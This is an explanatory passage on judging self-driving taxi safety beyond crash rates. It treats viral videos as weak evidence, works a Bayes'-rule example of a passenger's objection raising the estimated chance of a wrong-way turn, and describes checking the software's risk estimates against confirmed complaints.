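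Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. One example is the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco power cut. Crash rates are therefore a good response to the claim that Waymo's taxis injure more people than human drivers do, but not to complaints about a particular manoeuvre.

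### Whether alarm shows that a car is unsafe

The number of alarming videos is weak evidence of how often self-driving cars make mistakes. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so an error that happens once in a million miles would happen several times a week. People are also more likely to film a driverless car than a human driver who makes the same mistake. A correct decision may look wrong if the video doesn't show what the car was reacting to.

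Alarm is still evidence about the event itself, and a car could use it much like a sensor reading. Suppose the taxi's second look reduced the probability of a wrong-way turn to 2.1%, and the passenger then shouts that the street is one-way. If passengers object to half of wrong-way turns and 5% of legal ones, the probability rises to about 18% by Bayes' rule. Turning would then have an expected loss of about 180, compared with 50 for stopping, so the taxi should not turn yet.

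In several of the best-documented cases, the people who objected were right about what the car had done. The bus cameras in Austin recorded real violations, and the passenger on Highway 101 was in a real construction zone. These cases don't show how often observers are right, because mistaken complaints rarely lead to an investigation or a recall.

A company could test whether its software underestimates risk by checking each complaint against the car's recordings and the risk the software had calculated. If the software gave each of 1,000 manoeuvres a 1% chance of being a wrong-way entry, about ten of them should be wrong-way entries. If complaints lead the company to confirm 30 in that group, the software underestimated the risk by a factor of at least three, because there may be others that nobody reported.
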